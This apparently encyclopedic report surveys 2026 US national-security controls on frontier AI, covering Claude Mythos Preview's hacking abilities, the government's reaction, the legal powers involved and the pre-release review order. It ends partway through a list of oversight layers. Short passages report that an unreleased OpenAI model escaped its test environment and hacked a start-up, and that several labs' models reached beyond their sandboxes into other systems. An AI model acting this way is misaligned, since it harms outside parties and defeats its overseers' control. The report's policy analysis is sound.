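# National-security restrictions on frontier AI research and their effect on the commercial AI market

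## Why governments worry about commercially built AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when its developer builds it. In the United States, private companies known as frontier labs build these models and sell access to them. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. During 2026 the federal government began to treat their strongest models as a matter of national security. Officials asked to test models before customers could have them, and in some cases decided which customers could have them at all. These measures also affect the market, because they can hold back a product that investors have already paid for while a competitor, perhaps a foreign one, may be selling something similar.

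### How a frontier lab works as a business

A lab first trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through an artificial neural network, on many thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. It then tests the model to see what it is good for and what harm it could do. Work that makes AI systems more capable, or finds out what they can do, is called capabilities research, and training is the expensive part of it.

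Most people outside the company use a released model without getting a copy. They send requests to computers run by the lab or a cloud company and pay by volume. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that set off much of the 2026 debate. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and then cannot control who runs them.

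Sales pay for part of the next model. The research firm Sacra put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. Investors supply much of the rest. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the company's share-sale filing that it had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A company with commitments that large needs its next models to come out roughly on time and to sell.

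Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers shares in the company to the public. By law, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty gives the directors some room to forgo profit, but the company must still fund its next training run.

Who buys AI also matters. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the market into businesses, consumers, governments and the lab's own internal use. Labs use their models for AI research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as having AI build better AI. A model that no customer has seen can therefore still be valuable to the lab.

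### What is different from the bomb and the early computer

According to CNAS, powerful technologies in the twentieth century usually moved from university research to a government programme and then to private firms. European academics supplied the first ideas for nuclear energy, the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 later allowed companies to run civilian power plants. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) adds that space travel, stealth aircraft, personal computing and the internet also came out of government projects or large public funding, whereas scaling up AI has been "essentially a private-sector activity". The paper attributes this difference to AI quickly finding paying users, while nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate customers, and to capital markets now funding projects so large that they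 once needed government money.

The contrast has limits. AI grew out of government-funded science, and the Manhattan Project leaned heavily on DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler. But the state was the paymaster there, which let it decide who worked on the project, who heard about the results and who received the product. With frontier AI the company makes those decisions, and officials may learn of a dangerous capability only when the company tells them. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, complain that government knows "worryingly little" about a technology it is not inventing. (Buchanan also advises AI companies, Anthropic among them.)

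A state that wants some of that control back can step in at four points:

- Research. The state can pause, limit or take over the training and testing of a model before there is anything to sell. This cuts deepest into the business, because every later product depends on the work.
- Publication of results. Researchers write up methods and findings, and the state can delay or forbid this. The lab may go on selling its model while other scientists, and rivals, learn less about how it works.
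- Release. The model exists and the lab has spent the money, but the state delays or blocks its sale. Unless the order goes further, staff can keep using the model internally, including to build its successor.
- The choice of who may use it. The lab may sell, though only to some customers: named companies, vetted specialists, people of a certain nationality. This requires lasting control over access, so it fails for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

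Officials often speak of "restricting AI" without saying whether they mean delaying a model's release or halting research. A thirty-day wait before release costs a lab a month of sales from one model, while a research halt of the same length can delay all the models that follow.

### What officials are afraid of

Misuse by attackers is the most familiar worry. CNAS warns that a capable model could make it easier to carry out cyberattacks, develop biological and chemical weapons, spread mass disinformation and support an enemy's military operations. Developers build in safeguards, but users find ways around them, and each company decides how strong to make them. The market does not reliably correct weak safeguards, because a customer who wants a good coding assistant has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same product to hack into a hospital. Controls on the release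 of models and on who can use them are the natural response.

They do much less about theft. A model's weights are a file, and a rival state that copies the file avoids the cost of training. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the most valuable target may be a model that nobody outside the lab has heard of. It argues that Chinese developers could get cheap systems of similar ability from a stolen model through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. That would let them sidestep American export controls on chips and undercut American firms on price.

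The known cases involve designs rather than the weights of a frontier model. Intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of its designs, and in March 2024 the Justice Department indicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for allegedly passing chip designs to China. Still, Buchanan and Collins think the labs probably guard their secrets far less well than the atomic and space programmes did, because the government has had so little part in the work. Blocking a release does not protect a model from theft if it is stored on a poorly defended server, so people worried about theft focus instead on the research and what the lab publishes.

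Governments also want the best models for their own intelligence agencies and armed forces, and they want rivals to have something worse. Buchanan and Collins recall that Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany mastered it first. The commercial concern, according to CNAS, is that a competitor with a large share of the world AI market could make other countries depend on it.

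These concerns support different policies. Fear of misuse is a reason to hold a model back, while fear of falling behind is a reason to move quickly and to sell American models abroad before China sells its own. CNAS acknowledges that a race tempts everyone to skimp on safety, but that pausing until the risks are solved could give the lead to a country that does not pause. The same paper also lists a concern about control, that AI systems may act in ways their developers did not intend, but this played a smaller part in Washington's reaction to the model that made these concerns urgent.

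### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it declined to put the model on general sale because of the model's skill at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Nicholas Carlini, Newton Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's testers had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for being secure. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

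After finding a flaw, an attacker must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos Preview improved more at this than at finding flaws. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since repaired, Anthropic's previous best model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to join such pieces into a full chain of attack.

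Carlini and colleagues note that nobody had trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which business customers pay for. This may be the most awkward fact for any government, because a regulator cannot easily tell a lab to leave out the dangerous skill without also holding back those improvements.

Outsiders could not check most of these claims at first. Anthropic chose to withhold the details because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, but it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them so that it could later prove what it had known. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was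 also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute did not claim that the model could beat a well-defended target.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to defenders first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage. The company aimed to repair the most important systems before comparable models spread, and it did not expect a long head start. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point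 to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that by early June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and predicting that many other developers might have models of this class within six to twelve months.

### How Washington reacted

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out", though Anthropic had presented the decision as its own. Both accounts can be true, but they differ on who was in charge, which is still unresolved.

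The government also wanted to use the model itself, even though President Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of them. By mid-April agencies were asking whether they could use Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked the company conceded its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April for talks that both sides called productive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

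Two weeks later the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) describes two objections. The first was about security. Anthropic was then investigating how a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission. The second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the new customers without slowing the government's own use, so officials were weighing the company's sales against their own access. The National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence and code-breaking, already had access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes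 Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* traces the administration's new tone on AI safety to the alarm over Mythos. That change led to Executive Order 14409 in June, which set up voluntary government testing of models before release. Later that month, Anthropic withdrew two newer models to comply with a government order.

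### The charge of exaggeration

Many people think the AI labs exaggerate the danger. The most influential has been David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's AI adviser and now co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers. Six months before Mythos, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Bryan Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). By regulatory capture, he meant that the company was frightening the government into rules that it could afford to follow but its smaller competitors could not. By August 2026 he was warning against a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would have to wait for approval, that China would not impose the same wait, and that too few people would end up with power over AI (Jeremy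 Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026).

The evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathered the public test results and found the model about seven months ahead of trend on tests that mostly measure exploit writing, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at it, and Glasswing spent heavily on the search, which would have raised the count anyway. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat older tools. Epoch AI concludes that the abilities were more than hype. The independent developer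 Simon Willison gives his view in the title of *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Sacks, in a podcast quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), complained that Amodei had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, but then allowed that there was "some truth to it".

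A company can be right about a danger and still profit from the rules that follow. Amodei's reply, according to Kahn, is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is a fair answer to the idea that regulation must kill competition, but a weaker answer to Sacks's point about the queue for federal testing, because restaurants do not have to wait for a federal test of each new product while foreign competitors keep selling theirs.

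## Which legal powers can reach private AI research

No American statute gives officials a general power to inspect, classify or halt AI research at a private company. They must rely on older powers that Congress and past presidents created for government secrets, patents, nuclear weapons, exports and wartime production. Each power applies under different conditions, such as when a company signs a government contract or files a patent application.

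Suppose a frontier lab with no government contract discovers a method for training equally capable models with a tenth of the usual computing power. National-security officials would care a great deal, because a rival who learned the method could build a frontier model with far fewer chips. The lab may want to publish the method, sell a model trained with it, explain it to engineers who are foreign nationals, or keep working on it.

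### Classification

The state restricts classified information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the information must belong to one of eight broad categories. One covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which would easily include the lab's method.

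Under the ownership condition, no official can classify the lab's result, because the lab paid for the work and did it on its own computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the policy as protecting "government-held information". If the lab had done the work under a government contract or grant and the result seemed to need classification, the lab would have to protect it and pass it to the relevant agency, which would have 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Classification normally lasts ten years, and officials can extend it to 25.

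The order also forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, and from classifying basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". The second rule would give AI researchers on a government contract little protection, because an official could plausibly argue that a method for building better hacking models is clearly related to national security.

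### Secrecy orders on patents

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 created the current system, which covers even inventions in which the government has no stake. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner of Patents shows the defence agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency head thinks it would, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed every year, and during a declared national emergency it stays in force until six months after the emergency ends.

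The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. If the owner and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to an older copy of the same chapter of the U.S. Code.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. New orders rose from 45 to 356 a year over the same period, and the Navy and Air Force accounted for most of the 2024 total. A speaker in the patent-law video *Your patent sucks* puts the number in force at 6,543 for fiscal 2025. Few of these orders apply to private inventors without government ties. The Patent Office calls those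 "John Doe" orders, and the same speaker counts 18 of them in fiscal 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI training methods can trigger a review.

The lab can avoid a secrecy order by keeping the method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, because the Patent Office then has no application to review. Even with an order in force, the criminal penalty is for disclosing the invention or filing abroad without permission, so the statute leaves the lab room to use the method in its own data centres.

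### Restricted data

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. A private physicist who works out a bomb design from library books has produced restricted data, and anyone who passes it on with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States commits a crime. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is "about to" break the law, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*.

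An official has to decide that private work falls under the Act. *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*, as reprinted by FindLaw, reserves this decision for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who must make it in writing and announce it publicly without revealing the details. Such decisions seem to be rare. The Federation of American Scientists first reported that SILEX, a process for enriching uranium, was the only case, then corrected itself after an Energy Department official recalled at least one more, involving a laser technique.

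Zhang and Henderson think the Act could already apply to AI models. If a model gives a user instructions for a nuclear weapon, its answer may be restricted data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. For an open-weight model, the weights might also count, because nobody can reliably filter the model's output once people have downloaded it. Officials could use this reading to block the release of a particular model, but it gives them no power over the lab's training method, which has nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

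### Export control

Export controls require government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or persons. Congress gave the Commerce Department its current export-control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations and can require a licence because of what an item is, where it is going or how the buyer will use it.

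If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Explaining a controlled design to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco is legally much like sending it to Canada. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

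The bureau can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 they sent one to Anthropic, ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

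Export law regulates transfers, not research, so a lab staffed entirely by Americans could continue its work. But frontier labs also employ foreign nationals. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warns that a control on foreign employees could exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and in the long run would make it very hard to recruit abroad.

### Do weights and remote access count as exports?

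Commentators find it easiest to apply export law to model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that letting a foreign employee handle them is probably a release of technology. That release would not necessarily need a licence. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the control list, but Commerce rescinded the rule in May 2025. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the licence requirement did not apply to open-weight models anyway.

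Remote access is much more contested. A customer in Paris who uses a model on a server in Virginia never receives the weights or the code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this use as a release. It cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access alone does not reveal technology, and the bureau's long-standing view that cloud computing is a service outside the regulations. The June letter was also weak because it applied to every foreign national, while the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes China and Russia.

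Commerce's best reply is probably that remote access makes distillation possible. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good legal answer, but Commerce's argument is stronger on the facts, because Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, extracted its models' abilities through distillation.

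Rozenshtein suggests that the export regulations could instead apply to a model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. A reply containing the key steps of an attack might therefore be an export, even if the user never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the June letter restricted the models and did not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help to build.

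Commerce seems to hold the broad view. When it loosened the restrictions later in June, it wrote in its letter that listed companies would "no longer" need a licence for deemed exports of Mythos 5 to their foreign employees, which implies they had needed one before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that even indirect use might count, for example when an internal tool passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the government's reading.

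The government could try sanctions law instead. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

### The Defense Production Act

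The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a tool for increasing industrial production. It lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets officials collect information from companies about what they make and what they could make. President Biden used this information-gathering power in Executive Order 14110 in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

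The government would most likely use the act to demand information from the lab with the new training method, or to place an order that the lab must fill ahead of its commercial customers' orders. Using the act to stop the research would be harder. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, so an administration could try to direct chips or data-centre capacity away from a training run. That would be an untested use of a power designed for shortages, and the lab would surely argue in court that there was no shortage to relieve.

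### Open science and free speech

The Export Administration Regulations do not cover published technology or the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions for business or national-security reasons. Research by company scientists can qualify if they are free to publish it. A lab that hides its method from competitors is therefore more exposed to export control than one that posts the method online, where the foreign rivals that worry officials can also read it.

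National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, takes a similar approach to government-funded research. It leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and officials are supposed to classify work that needs to be secret. A university scientist with a federal grant can cite this policy. It doesn't directly protect a company spending its own money, but ordinary classification doesn't apply to that company anyway.

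If the government ordered the lab not to publish, the lab would invoke the First Amendment. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens, but they have occasionally allowed them. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources, but the government argued that the danger lay in putting the ideas together for the first time. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case that autumn after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

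In the encryption case, by contrast, courts initially ruled against the government. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and discuss it at conferences. The export rules of the time treated encryption as a weapon and required a licence. In 1996 a district court agreed with him that software can be speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel also sided with him on source code, which programmers read, but did not extend the ruling to object code, which only machines run. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, which left no binding precedent.

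Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, infer that the First Amendment probably protects a training algorithm but not a model's weights. Researchers can explain and argue about an algorithm, while weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. They argue that a law classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Both authors favour strong limits on dangerous AI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle. They add that research in a commercial lab may get less protection than research at a university.

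A hydrogen bomb has one use, and the judge in 1979 could easily see the danger. A cheaper training method would also make customer-service software cheaper, and the harm would come only after someone else had built a model and misused it. That harm would not fit an ordinary reading of "direct" and "immediate".

### What could happen to the training method

The table applies each power to the lab, assuming that it still has no government contract.

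| Power | Publishing the method | Selling the model | Telling foreign staff | Continuing the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Patent secrecy order | Can stop it if the lab has applied for a patent | Probably cannot, if the sale does not reveal the method | Can stop the lab telling people who do not already know | Cannot stop it |
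| Restricted data | Cannot stop it | Only if the model can reveal nuclear-weapon secrets | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Export control | Doubtful, because published technology is exempt | Can stop foreign sales if remote access is an export | Can stop it if the method needs a licence | Only indirectly, by excluding foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | Cannot stop it | Can put government orders first | Cannot stop it | Only indirectly, if officials divert computing |

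Export control matters most here. A new training method would probably not be on any control list, so Commerce would have to learn of it and send the lab a letter requiring a licence before the lab published. If the lab then posted its paper without a licence, a court would face much the same question as in *Bernstein*, though that case involved a student rather than a company.

An export order does not formally restrict American customers' access. But in June, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A lab in the same position could lose its home market under a rule about foreigners, at least until it built a way to check who its customers were.

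### New orders and bills

Executive Order 14409, the voluntary-testing order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, did not add a power to stop research. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, but the clause applies only to its own section. The order did not change export law, and the letter to Anthropic came ten days after the signing. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the administration's unpublished review framework as a de facto licensing system.

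Of the bills before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act is the most relevant to the dispute over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, and it would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. If the bill became law, Commerce would still have to establish that a particular model was controlled, and it has had no general listing for model weights since it rescinded the Biden rule.

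Other proposals concern testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions House bill H.R. 6356, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that covers security testing of frontier models. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). OpenAI had not yet released the model, so a power that applied only from release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

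To keep the training method itself secret, Congress would probably have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act for AI. Mark and Scher see that act as the natural precedent, but they expect courts to demand clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on so much power over an industry. They are more optimistic about a licence for releasing models than about a law that makes research secret, as courts already have a framework for judging such a licence.

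## How the United States reviews models before release

Congress has not required AI developers to get a licence before they release a model, so the Trump administration asks them to voluntarily submit their strongest models for testing. Executive Order 14409 sets out the procedure, known as pre-release review, in a few paragraphs. A separate framework contains the details, but the White House has shown it only to companies it chose to brief.

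### Testing before the order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the government's earlier testing of unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier labs.

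On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. CAISI would look for risks in cybersecurity, misuse and national security more broadly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The centre had by then carried out more than forty evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a critical account that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

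The White House was already planning something larger. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Others spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. This was a much stronger idea than early access, because the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a new drug.

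Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June. The May draft allowed agencies up to 90 days with a model, and the final order allows up to 30. Both versions described the framework as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing, so supporters of FDA-style approval for AI had apparently lost the argument before Sacks intervened.

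### The first approach and the benchmark

Under section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can start the process by asking the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The order does not require developers to ask.

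In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions, according to Axios's sources in *Scoop* (2026). Reviewing models this late keeps the government out of the research itself, but it could not prevent an accident like the escape of OpenAI's unreleased model.

The government then runs the model through a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are responsible for developing the benchmark. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others.

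Outsiders do not know what the benchmark contains. It may resemble the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos Preview, but it could also use techniques and software flaws that no public body would describe.

Under the order, the benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful for building a biological weapon would not qualify. The August framework may be broader. People briefed on it told Axios that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A lab could therefore be unsure whether its next model was covered. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a developer learns.

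### Thirty days with the government

If the model is covered, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", not before public release, as news reports usually say. The order doesn't limit how long trusted partners can have the model before the public does, so a lab could finish the review and still not sell the model to the public for months.

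According to Axios, the framework requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model during the review, and it limits employees' access. Axios does not specify whether this means the government's employees, the lab's or both. Keeping most officials away from the model protects the company's secrets, but if the limits apply to the lab's own researchers, they would delay research as well as sales.

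The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It also warns that federal systems holding this sensitive material could become targets. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but labs have to trust several agencies to apply them well.

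National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick share the lead on the review, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026). A company that gets different answers from them has no obvious person to settle the matter.

The order does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. It does not allow them to extend the 30 days, demand changes to the model or forbid its release. Presumably they would raise the problem with the company, which would have good reasons to listen. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, even though the review is voluntary.

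### Choosing the trusted partners

A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a restricted model before, or instead of, the general public. The developer and the government choose these partners together, whereas Anthropic drew up its own list for Project Glasswing. Under the order, the purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

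The order sets no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. A large bank or a hospital chain could plausibly be chosen, and a company left off the list would have no published standard to cite. In August it was also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify, according to Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment on the framework, and Britain did not answer Axios's questions.

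### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected the White House to publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

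On 4 August, the White House briefed more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies not at the briefing worried that firms might decline to take part because they knew too little about the review. The companies at the briefing also heard that the administration planned a public event to promote the framework, which it was not publishing.

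Many smaller developers will probably never face the review, because their models are not advanced enough. The secrecy is a bigger problem for a company catching up with the leaders. It has to plan its first frontier release around rules it has not seen, while its largest competitors have read them and three have commented on them.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, and Axios reports that it expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Officials said at the August meeting that they were considering including these models, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). The exemption is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model, so testing before release is the government's only chance to catch a problem.

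On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but asks for the standards, the requirements and an account of how the review works. The signatories also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

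The White House had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain, because its AI Security Institute relies on American labs for access to the models it tests.

### Self-policing and the intelligence agencies

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

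- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
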